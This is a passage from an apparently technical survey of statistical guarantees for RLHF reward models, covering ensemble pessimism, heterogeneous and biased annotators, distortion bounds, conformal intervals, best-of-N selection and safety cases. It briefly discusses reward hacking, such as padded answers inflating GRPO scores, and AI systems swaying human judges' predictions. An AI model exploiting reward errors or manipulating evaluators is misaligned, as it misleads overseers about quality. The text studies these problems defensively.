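Another common precaution is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Developers may average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They assume a probability distribution for the reward r of each response. An imagined opponent may replace this distribution with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The resulting pessimistic reward is

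−β log(average of exp(−r/β))

When β is very large, the opponent gains nothing by making changes, and the formula gives the average reward. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest possible reward. If rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1, for an average of 1.4. With β = 1, the formula gives 0.43 and the variance rule gives 0.6, so they roughly agree. With β = 0.25, the formula gives −0.60, but the variance rule gives −1.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The variance rule is therefore unsafe as an approximation when β is small and the models fall into groups with very different scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because ten scores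 are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution.

They also derive a version with the signs reversed, which rewards uncertainty, by treating a high reward as evidence that a response is optimal and applying Bayes' theorem. An ordinary Bayesian who maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty would neither penalise nor reward uncertainty and would use the average reward.

Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and their formula guarantees nothing about the true reward. It protects against an opponent who reweights the assumed distribution, subject to a penalty set by β. The opponent can't use a reward that has zero probability under that distribution. If all ten models score a bad response at 2, every version of the formula returns 2. Models trained on the same votes can easily share such a mistake.

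## When people do not answer as the preference model assumes

Reward models can share a mistake that came from the people who voted. Most of the guarantees so far assume that preference data come from one typical person with fixed rewards, whose errors are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that, under these assumptions, preferences are never cyclic (A over B, B over C, but C over A) and answers do not depend on who the annotator is. Real data often violate these assumptions, and collecting more votes corrects only some of the resulting errors.

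### Disagreement between people

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 3 units of reward, and the other 40% prefer B by 10. Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own rewards. The first group picks A 95% of the time and the second group almost never does, so A wins about 57% of comparisons. With unlimited data, a fitted model gives A a reward log(0.572/0.428), or about 0.29, higher than B's. But B's average reward across people is higher than A's by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 units.

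More votes only make the model more certain of the 0.29. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.29 would produce the same votes, and in that population A really is better. If each person votes once, no method can tell the two populations apart. The problem is in the loss L, because the votes don't determine regret in average utility. The class C can still describe the votes, since 57% is a valid Bradley-Terry probability, so a guarantee about how people vote could still be true. With three or more responses, C usually fails too, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry voters rarely follows a single Bradley-Terry formula.

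Once a preference is strong, making it stronger barely changes the votes. If the 40% preferred B by only 4 units, A would be better on average, yet its share of the votes would rise only from 57.2% to 57.9%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out the effect for linear rewards. When the feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted θ is proportional to an average of people's own θs, with each person weighted by the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, so people who are surest of their choices count least. In one of their examples, 70% of people prefer a response by 1 unit and 30% dislike it by M units, and the fitted model recommends it however large M is.

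Their remedy is to train the reward model to predict which response the majority picks in each pair, ignoring the size of the majority. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority's choice is also the better response on average, so the method finds the right ranking with enough data. In a test with simulated people calibrated to real users, the share of pairs ranked against the population's average preference fell from 12% to 8%. But the method learns more slowly. For linear rewards, its error shrinks like n^(−1/3) with n votes, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many votes instead of the usual 100 times. It also doesn't help in the 60/40 example, where the utilities are lopsided and the majority picks A.

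Collecting a different kind of data may help when collecting more pairwise votes does not. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise votes cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed population, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

More data does help with a milder kind of disagreement, in which people share the same rewards but differ in how reliably they choose. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward difference by a reliability factor that depends on known features of the annotator, such as age. They derive confidence intervals for the rewards, assuming linear rewards and independent samples. But their model could fit the 60/40 example only by giving one group a negative reliability, which they interpret as "non-expert or even adversarial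 behavior", even though that group simply wants something else.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove worst-case bounds that drop the assumption of a single typical user. Each person has their own utilities u, between 0 and 1, and follows the Bradley-Terry formula with rewards of β × u. The number β sets how reliably people pick what they like better. With unlimited votes,

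distortion = the largest value, over all populations, of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the learned policy)

The best achievable policy is subject to the same KL limit as the learned one. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means some population gets only half of what it could have had. In these units, the 60/40 example has β = 10. If each person assigns a utility of 0 to the response they like less, A has an average utility of 0.18 and B has 0.40, so choosing A gives a ratio of 2.2.

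The paper compares RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that needs no reward model. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. The bounds below use

D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

| Method | Distortion | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one vote per person | at least D | at least 2.5 |
| Nash learning, with or without a KL limit | exactly D | 2.5 |
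| RLHF without a KL limit | more than D, at most D²; at least about β when β is large | between 2.5 and 6.4 |
| RLHF with a KL limit | grows at least exponentially in β | no upper bound given |

Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

A population with β = 5 shows why no method can beat D. Suppose 2.5% of people assign a utility of 1 to one special response and 0 to all others. The rest assign 0 to the special response and 0.01 to every other response. Every pair then splits 50–50, so the votes do not reveal which response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.025 and the others have 0.010, so a method that must guess among many responses loses a factor of 2.5 in average utility.

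The loss here is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ratio makes this case look worse than it is. Replacing 0.01 with 0.4 and rebalancing the two groups lowers the ratio to 1.9 but raises the loss to 0.21. The second population is therefore worse when measured by regret.

The proof for Nash learning is short. Let U(π) be the average utility of the learned policy and U(π\*) that of the best allowed one. Straight lines bound the logistic curve, which gives

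win rate of π against π\* − ½ ≤ β × (U(π)/4 − ℓ × U(π\*))

where ℓ is the logistic function of β, minus ½, divided by β. No allowed policy beats the Nash policy on average, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Hence U(π) is at least 4ℓ × U(π\*), and 1/(4ℓ) equals D. Nash learning still picks A in the 60/40 example, because A wins most comparisons. The theorem only promises that the ratio never exceeds 5.

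RLHF can do far worse under a KL limit, but only in unusual cases. Suppose β = 10, and 2 people in 10,000 assign a utility of 1 to response b and 0 to responses a and c. Everyone else assigns 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to b. On average, a is about 500 times as good as b. However, b beats c in 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons, while a beats c in only 2.2. If c appears more than about 21,000 times as often as a or b in the data, these small win rates largely determine the fit, and b gets a higher reward than a. This does no harm as long as the policy can give c, the best response. But if the original model almost never gives c and a tight KL limit keeps it that way, training favors b over a.

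The example requires preference data in which one response is common even though the original model almost never produces it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the responses in the data follow the same distribution as the model's. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, focuses on this mismatch and analyses RLHF with clipped rewards. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential bound is therefore better evidence about the danger of mismatched data than about RLHF in general.

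All of these bounds still assume a good deal:

- Each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the same β for everyone.
- Utilities are comparable between people and have a meaningful zero.
- The voters are independent draws from the population that will use the system.
- The responses to a prompt form a fixed list, and people compare every pair on it.

The zero matters because distortion is a ratio. If the 60% in the first example gave A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0.7, instead of 0.3 and 0, everyone would vote as before, but the ratio for choosing A would fall from 2.2 to 1.4.

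Treating users differently can avoid part of the loss. A developer that knew each user's group could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, raising average utility from 0.40 to 0.58. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that achieves the bound D for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The developer has to know the groups in advance, and groups that don't predict preferences don't improve the worst case.

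### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce it, because the response with the highest reward would have to win all its comparisons. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) also proves the converse, that if there is no cycle, some reward model ranks every pair as the majority does. In the paper's random model of preferences, with at least three labellers, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. But a cycle among mediocre responses is harmless if one good response beats them all.

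The Bradley-Terry formula can also fail when preferences contain no cycles, because it requires the sizes of the majorities to fit together in a specific way. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, the formula requires A to beat C by exactly four to one.

Here the class C is wrong, and more data don't help. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities, where each pair is weighted by how often people compare it. The fitted model therefore depends on the mix of comparisons, as a straight line fitted to a curve depends on where the curve is sampled. In the three-way cycle, comparing each pair equally often gives all three responses the same reward. If nearly all comparisons are A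 against B and B against C, the model ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true rate is 33%. If nearly all are B against C and C against A, it ranks B first.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a less symmetric example with four responses, in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time and c beats b 64% of the time. By average log-odds, people's choices favour the group {a, b} over {c, d}, but the best-fitting rewards favour {c, d}.

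Nash learning handles cycles better because it never converts votes into rewards. In the three-way cycle, it gives each response a third of the time, and no other policy is preferred to that mix more than half the time. Whether this is a good outcome depends on why the cycle exists. If it comes from people with different but consistent tastes, average utility still makes sense, though we may not be able to infer it from the votes. If one person's preferences are cyclic, that person has no true reward, so regret is undefined.

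### Judges who are wrong in the same direction

Suppose that, on some prompts, one response sounds more confident than the other, and 60% of people pick the confident one. In one possible world they pick it because it is better, and in another it is worse but its tone misleads them. The votes look the same in both worlds, so a policy that follows them does well in the first and badly in the second, however many votes we collect. A guarantee that assumes the better response wins more often excludes the second world from C. If C includes both worlds, no method can guarantee a small regret.

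When the two worlds produce slightly different votes, data help, but perhaps slowly. Suppose hard inputs make up a share α of all inputs, and the two worlds have opposite rewards on them. In both worlds people pick the better response on a hard input with probability ½ + ε, and their votes on other inputs reveal nothing about which world they are in. Let γ be the regret from following the best policy for the wrong world. After votes on n randomly drawn inputs, every method has, in at least one of the worlds, an expected regret of at least

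(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε), or about 8ε² for small ε

Each vote on a hard input adds κ to the KL divergence between the data from the two worlds, and other votes add nothing, so n votes add nακ on average. By a standard inequality, anyone who guesses the world from such data is wrong with probability at least ¼ exp(−nακ). If hard inputs make up 1% of the total and ε = 0.05, the regret can still be 9% of γ after 5,000 votes. If hard inputs are ten times rarer, or the signal is about three times weaker, it takes ten times as many votes to reach the same bound.

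The formula comes from a working paper, *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), whose set-up differs slightly from the one above. In the paper, the better response and the direction of people's bias both flip from one world to the other. The votes are therefore identical in both worlds, as in the example of the confident responses, and the regret in one world is at least γ/2 however many votes the developer collects. The exponential bound is correct for the version above, in which people are barely informative rather than misled.

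Gaikwad proposes a flag that identifies the hard inputs, so that the developer can collect votes only on those. With ε = 0.05, about 460 votes on flagged inputs reduce the regret to a tenth of γ, although finding those inputs means screening about 46,000 if α is 1%. Without the flag, the lower bound is 4,600 votes. But the flag doesn't help when people are misled, because it shows where they may be wrong, not whether they are. To find that out, the developer needs to know the direction of the bias or get feedback from a source that doesn't share it.

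Later outcomes could be such a source. *RLHS* (2025) warns that people who judge a response immediately have to predict its consequences, and that an AI system can influence those predictions. Its method simulates the consequences before asking for feedback. Models trained this way served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. However, an AI model generates the simulation, which may also miss some consequences.

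Another approach is to assume a limit on the total bias. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes that each feedback source's cumulative deviation from the true preference probabilities is at most ω, and proves upper and lower bounds on regret that scale the same way with ω. As with Huber's η for regression, the developer has to supply ω, because it can't be estimated from votes that all share the same bias.

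### Many answers from few people

Dependence between answers affects the slot Q, and the right kind of additional data does help with this problem. Suppose 1,000 people each make 100 comparisons, and errors in any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of an average is then 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times what independent answers would give, so the 100,000 votes provide as much information as about 16,800 independent ones. A developer who ignores this reports standard errors that are too small by a factor of 2.4, and the resulting 95% confidence intervals contain the true value only about 58% of the time.

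Doubling the number of answers per person raises the effective number of votes only to about 18,300, and it cannot exceed 20,000 however many more answers these people give. Doubling the number of people raises it to 33,600. This assumes that different people make independent errors. If all annotators follow the same misleading guideline, they share a bias that recruiting more annotators who follow it will not remove.

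The bounds of Gölz and colleagues allow any correlation between one person's answers because they count people instead of votes. Their error terms therefore keep shrinking only as the number of people grows. If ten responses are equally likely to appear in comparisons, answers beyond about the first 100 per person do not improve the bound. Most guarantees for linear reward models count votes, so a developer who applies them to a small pool of annotators should at least compute the standard errors by person.

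### Guarantees without the Bradley-Terry formula

The proof in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), does not support its claim that small departures from the Bradley-Terry model sharply increase the number of comparisons needed to rank items. Guo states that ranking n items takes about n log n comparisons if the model is exactly right, but about n²/γ² if the true probabilities differ from it by any γ above zero. The full proof derives a requirement of log n/(4γ²), then equates this with n²/γ² without justification. For 500 items and γ = 0.08, the two expressions give about 240 and 39 million.

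The claimed formula can't be right as a worst-case result. Halving γ from 0.08 to 0.04 would quadruple the requirement to 156 million. But all true preferences within 0.04 of the Bradley-Terry model are also within 0.08 of it, so the worst case for γ = 0.04 can't be harder than the worst case for γ = 0.08.

In other work from 2026, Brodkey and colleagues give up the formula more successfully by changing the loss. They first prove that in each listed group, no fixed policy within the KL limit beats the learned one by more than a certain margin. This guarantee holds however people choose, even if their preferences go in circles. They use Bradley-Terry only to convert the margin into average utility.

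The guarantee again requires a lot of data. Suppose there are four responses, no effective KL limit, ten groups and δ = 5%, and one group makes up a tenth of users. With one vote from each of 100,000 users, the bound allows some other policy to win 75% of comparisons within that group. Lowering this to 55% takes about 2.3 million users. Both figures assume the more efficient of the two sampling schemes, which mostly collects votes on responses that the current policy is likely to give.

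Mohri and Zhong (2026) ask in *Mind the Gap* whether minimising the usual training loss also minimises the share of wrongly ranked pairs. They prove that no useful guarantee of this kind exists for networks that give very similar scores to very similar texts. Suppose everyone prefers the second of two nearly synonymous responses, but every network in the class scores them within 0.01 of each other. A network that gives both a score of 0 has a training loss of 0.693, and the lowest possible loss in the class is 0.688. The network's loss is almost optimal, but it ranks the only pair wrongly because Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a preference for the first response.

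They fix this by training the model to score the preferred response higher by a margin, which is larger for pairs that differ more in meaning. This method won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons in their tests of generated text. The negative result may matter less for a policy than for a ranking, since choosing the wrong near-synonym usually does users little harm. The theory also assumes that a correct ranking exists, so it does not cover cyclic preferences.

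## Guarantees tested on held-out human labels

A developer can treat the reward model as a black box and check it against fresh human labels, which avoids assumptions about rewards and about how people choose. These checks work for any reward model, including one that reasons in text before it scores, but the guarantees hold only for new cases drawn in the same way as the labelled ones.

### Counting errors

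Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that users send, generates a response to each, and asks people whether the reward model has badly over-rated it. If the true rate of such errors is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so a developer who finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. This binomial bound rises to 0.16% if the developer finds one error. In general, n cases without an error give a bound of about 3/n, so ruling out an error rate of one in a million takes 3 million labels.

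The labels have to be new. If a developer tests 20 reward models that each have an error rate of 0.1%, using a separate set of 3,000 cases for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one model shows no errors. For a model that shows none, an upper bound on the error rate that holds for all 20 models at once is 0.2%.

The test also works only for errors that people reliably recognise, such as a nonsensical answer with a top score. People often disagree about close comparisons, so no reward model would match 3,000 votes in a row. The test misses any bias that the labellers share with the reward model.

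### Picking the highest score

Suppose that 0.1% of outputs are badly over-rated, and the developer uses best-of-N sampling, generating 1,000 outputs and using the one with the highest score. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 is badly over-rated is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, and such an output tends to be chosen because its score is inflated. Selection can therefore make rare errors common among the outputs used, much as training does.

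| Pool size | Chance that the pool contains a badly over-rated output | Error-free labels on ordinary outputs needed to keep the pick's error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 300,000 |

The last column gives the worst case, in which the pick is over-rated whenever the pool contains an over-rated output. Testing the picks directly takes far fewer labels. If 300 random prompts each get a pool of 1,000 outputs, and people find no errors among the 300 picks, the error rate of the picks is below 1% with 95% confidence. This requires generating 300,000 outputs but labeling only 300. The developer has to repeat the test after changing the reward model, the language model or the pool size.

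*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that, for tasks with right and wrong answers, how often the top-scoring answer is wrong depends on the highest scores that correct and wrong answers get. Suppose half of all answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. The reward model then ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 67% of the time, but the top-scoring answer in a pool of 1,000 is wrong more than 99% of the time. The paper also derives a warning sign that needs only the scores, but it works best when the scores of correct and wrong answers form two separate groups.

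Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N sampling with up to 65,536 samples, and again found that extremely heavy-tailed errors cancel the benefit of selection while normally distributed errors do not.

Evaluating a choice with separate data doesn't necessarily solve the problem if the evaluation comes from a model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with an accurate, calibrated model and separate samples for choosing a treatment and evaluating it. None of the predicted benefit is real, because the chosen treatment lies where the data are sparse and the model is wrong.

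A more cautious developer could pick the output whose reward has the highest lower confidence limit. Liu and colleagues, who study annotators of varying reliability, prove that this rule's expected regret shrinks like 1/√n, but they assume linear rewards when deriving the limits. Conformal prediction produces intervals without that assumption.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the simplest version, called split conformal prediction. For a reward model that predicts people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, it works as follows:

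1. Train the reward model on one part of the data and then freeze it.
2. Take 999 other rated responses, the calibration set, and calculate the absolute difference between each rating and its predicted score.
3. Sort these 999 errors. For 90% interval coverage, take the 900th smallest, since 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. Suppose it is 1.5.
4. For a new response with a score of 7, report the interval from 5.5 to 8.5.

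This works if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the interval contains the rating. The argument holds even if the reward model is poor, but the intervals will be wider.

The 90% coverage is an average over both possible calibration sets and new cases. With 999 calibration cases, a particular set's coverage typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point. Covering rare errors again requires many labels. An interval with 99.9% coverage requires at least 999 calibration cases, and with exactly 999 it extends to the largest error among them.

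The interval also covers one person's rating rather than the average rating across people, and the average is closer to what we usually mean by reward. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) reviews results showing that, without further assumptions, useful intervals for the average rating of a particular response are generally impossible.

Comparisons are harder still because a vote for A over B provides no rating to subtract from the score. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using the Bradley-Terry formula again. It first builds a set of likely votes, which may contain "A wins", "B wins" or both, and which leaves out the actual vote with probability at most γ. It then keeps every reward difference under which a vote would fall in this set with probability at least 1 − γ/α. For example, with γ = 1% and α = 10%, if the set contains only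 "A wins", the method keeps every difference at which A would win at least 90% of the time, meaning differences of 2.2 or more. If the set contains both votes, it keeps every possible difference, so the comparison does not narrow the range.

When the formula is correct, the true difference is missing from the kept set with probability at most α. In general the bound is

α × (1 + Δ/γ)

where Δ is the average gap between the true and the modelled vote probabilities. With Δ = 5%, the bound rises from 10% to 60%. Raising γ to 5% lowers it to 20%, but a set containing only "A wins" then shows merely that A is at least as good as B. Protection against a wrong formula therefore makes the intervals less informative. The paper also proves that using these sets to train a policy can introduce a bias that more unlabelled prompts do not remove.

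### A conformal reward model and a moving policy

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply conformal prediction to ratings. Their reward model outputs a series of quantiles instead of one score. Neighbouring quantiles form bands that should each contain an equal share of the possible ratings. They use the calibration set to determine how many adjacent bands an interval needs. Responses with widely spread quantiles get wide intervals.

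During GRPO training, the method shrinks a response's advantage when its interval is wide. In the paper's illustration, someone asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8 and a padded, repetitive one scores 20, which raises the group average to 9. Ordinary GRPO therefore discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the padded one. If the padded answer has a wide interval, the new method gives its score little weight.

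Pan and colleagues prove 90% coverage for a response that the policy writes during training, provided that the response is exchangeable with the calibration cases. But those cases come from the reward model's original data, and training is meant to change the policy. Suppose the intervals miss 10% of ratings for each prompt. A policy that gives only the responses with missed ratings has zero coverage, and its KL divergence from the original policy can be as small as log 10, or 2.3 nats. In the 2026 comparison of robust training methods, the policies reached their best gold reward at divergences between 27 and 39 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee coverage once training has changed the policy, although the intervals might still work reasonably well in practice.

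A second theorem addresses coverage for individual responses, but it holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. It also requires the estimated quantiles to converge to the true ones and the distribution of ratings for each response to have a single peak. Neither theorem guarantees that the interval will widen for a response unlike anything in the data.

Pan and colleagues tested a more modest claim. On three datasets, they selected the half of the test cases with the narrowest intervals and measured how much of the variation in ratings the model explained.

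| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best rival | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 36% | 53% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | 77% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 96% | 99% |

The interval widths clearly help to identify trustworthy scores, though the lead over the best rival is small. The theorems concern how often the intervals contain the rating, but the table doesn't report this. The UltraFeedback ratings also come from an AI system, so coverage on that dataset would not show that the intervals capture human judgement. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but these results involve no policy training. They leave broader tests of training to future work and acknowledge that a severe shift during training could make the intervals less reliable.

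### An average over cases or the case at hand

Even with a fixed policy, 90% coverage is an average over cases. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. A reward model could fail in the same way on its top-scoring responses, which training and best-of-N sampling both favour. If its intervals cover only 40% of the top-scoring 5% of responses but 92.6% of the rest, the average is still 90%.

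Kiefer (1976), in *Admissibility of Conditional Confidence Procedures*, proposed reporting a confidence that depends on the data, high when the result is clear-cut and low when it isn't. He developed the idea further in 1977. Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, illustrates it with two measurements, each equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below an unknown number θ. If the measurements differ, their average is certainly θ. If they agree, subtracting 1 gives θ half the time. The procedure is right 75% of the time overall, but that is an odd figure to report once we have seen the data. Kiefer's approach reports 100% confidence when the measurements differ and 50% when they agree. These reports still average 75%, so they remain statements about long-run frequencies and need no prior.

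It is hard to decide which features of the data the confidence should depend on. Brown (1977), in *Conditional Confidence Statements and Confidence Estimators*, a comment on Kiefer's paper of the same name, stressed that the statistician has to choose these features in advance and report the bad cases as well as the good ones. For the standard 90% interval for a mean from two observations, Brown split the possible data sets by the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation. One split guarantees at least 94.7% coverage on one side but nothing on the other, while a different split guarantees at least 93.3% on one side and 80% on the other. Kiefer's criteria did not settle which features to use, and Berger reports that the theory therefore did not immediately lead to practical methods.

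In *The Foundations of Statistics Are There Any?* (Kiefer, 1977), Kiefer explained what such a number means using a coin that someone has flipped and hidden. He would still bet on heads at even odds, but would no longer call the probability of heads a half, because no chance event remained. A Bayesian had written to him that making confidence depend on the procedure was "lame, lame, lame". Kiefer thought it just as lame for a scientist's conclusion to depend on a personal prior.

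A reward model's score is the obvious feature to use. A developer can calibrate separately for the top-scoring 5% of responses and for the rest, and report an interval for each group. This requires enough labels in both groups but no assumption about rewards.

The groups can't shrink to single responses, though. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that, when features vary continuously, any method with guaranteed coverage for almost every individual case must produce intervals of infinite average length. The labelled cases never include exactly the new one, and without assumptions its rating could be completely different from its neighbours'. Barber and colleagues also prove that it helps little to require coverage only for groups above a minimum size. Suppose we want 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 1% of cases. An ordinary interval with 99.9% coverage overall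 achieves this, because even if all its misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it. No method can achieve it with substantially narrower intervals. Guarantees for a limited collection of groups, such as responses similar to a given one, can allow much narrower intervals.

Average coverage can be badly misleading for cases selected by their predictions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage for "interesting" cases may be far below the stated rate. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug discovery dataset in which over 30% of the seemingly promising predictions were wrong, although the stated error rate was 1%. To correct this, they calibrate using only the labelled cases that would also have been selected in place of the new case. If the developer picks the top score among 1,000 new cases, about two in every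 1,000 labelled cases qualify. A 90% interval needs at least nine qualifying cases, which takes about 4,500 labels. With only nine, the interval extends as far as the largest error among them.

### What reweighting has to know

A developer can sometimes reuse old labels after the policy changes. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with labelled responses from a policy that is already safe enough. If the new policy makes a response three times as likely, its label counts three times. They cap this ratio at β to limit how far the new policy can move. They raise β until any further increase would push the weighted failure rate, plus an allowance for the next response, over the chosen limit. The method includes the cap because prediction sets lose their coverage guarantee when they are used to choose a policy.

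The allowance treats the next response as a failure with the largest possible weight. With 3,000 labels, no failures and a limit of 1%, this requires roughly

β / (3,000 + β) ≤ 0.01

so the new policy can make any response at most about 30 times as likely. That corresponds to a divergence of at most 3.4 nats. At a divergence of 30 nats, the policy's responses are typically about 10 trillion times as likely as before, so the old labels would include practically nothing like them.

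Within that range, the method needs the probability of each response under both policies, which a language model can supply. It also needs a safe starting policy and a stable mix of prompts, because the developer has no ratio of probabilities for changes in what users ask. The guarantee is an average over prompts and calibration sets, and it includes an extra term for how much β would change if one labelled case were replaced. The guarantee applies to exact weights, but Prinster and colleagues had to approximate them.

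One experiment trained a small language model to design sequences that had to satisfy certain constraints. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints. The cap kept this share under control, and limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Those limits are far above the 1% a developer might want for harmful responses.

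Engineers who control physical systems face the same problem. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) reuses one policy's threshold for the next after adding a bound on how much the error can grow between them. To do this for a reward model, the developer would already need a bound on how much over-optimisation increases the error, which is what they are trying to find out. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) instead keeps adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives. This method guarantees the intended coverage only in the long run and only if the policy stabilises.

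Fresh labels avoid these requirements. Suppose a developer plans ten checkpoints, freezes the policy at each, and finds no errors in 530 new random responses from each frozen policy. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that all ten policies had error rates below 1% on the prompts sampled, but the policies between checkpoints remain untested.

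## Using a bound in an argument that a system is safe

An error rate below 1% on sampled prompts isn't enough to show that a system is safe to release. Someone still has to argue that the sample resembles real use and that the remaining errors are acceptable. In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, engineers set out such arguments in a document called a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), following a British defence standard, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer typically writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a system, and an independent third party reviews it.

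### A small safety case, claim by claim

Suppose a broadband company uses a language model to answer billing questions. The language model writes ten drafts for each question, and the company sends the one that a reward model scores highest. It sends 10,000 replies a day. Before launch, the developer ran the whole system on 3,000 random questions from the previous month and asked people to flag seriously wrong replies, and they flagged none. The developer now wants to show that serious errors will cost at most £625 a day on average.

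| | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 3,000 questions are a random sample of last month's questions | Records of the sampling |
| 2 | People would flag fewer than 0.1% of replies to such questions, with 95% confidence | A theorem, the binomial bound for held-out labels |
| 3 | People flag at least 80% of seriously wrong replies, so the true error rate is below 0.125% | Judgement, which the developer can test by planting errors |
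| 4 | Future questions, and the system that answers them, will be like those in the test | Judgement, with monitoring after launch |
| 5 | A seriously wrong reply costs at most £50 on average | Judgement about the setting |
| 6 | Serious errors therefore cost at most £625 a day on average | Arithmetic |
| 7 | £625 a day is acceptable | A value judgement |

Only claim 2 rests on a theorem, and it is probably not the weakest part of the argument. Suppose the developer thinks claims 3, 4 and 5 each have a 10% chance of being false. Before the labels arrive, the chance that at least one of claims 2 to 5 will turn out false is then at most 5% + 3 × 10% = 35%. Collecting 6,900 labels instead of 3,000, and again finding no errors, would raise the confidence in claim 2 from 95% to 99.9%, but the 35% bound would fall only to about 30%. Planting errors to see whether people notice them would be a better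 use of the money.

The 10% figures are opinions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that outsiders will struggle to trust an argument whose probabilities they cannot reproduce. It proposes a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for collecting expert estimates, that uses language models in place of the experts. Figures produced this way could be easier to reproduce and still be wrong.

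A theorem about regret could replace claim 2, but the developer would then have to defend more claims. For the pessimistic policy of Zhu and colleagues, the developer would have to argue that reward is linear in known features, that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the comparisons cover the best policy.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, would object to the whole example. They complain that most safety cases proposed for advanced AI justify a finished system by pointing to tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. British regulators and engineers, who have used safety cases since the nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, call cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". A fuller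 case for a reward model would also explain how the developer chose the comparisons and annotators, and why the developer let the policy move so far from the original model.

### Frequent small errors and rare disasters

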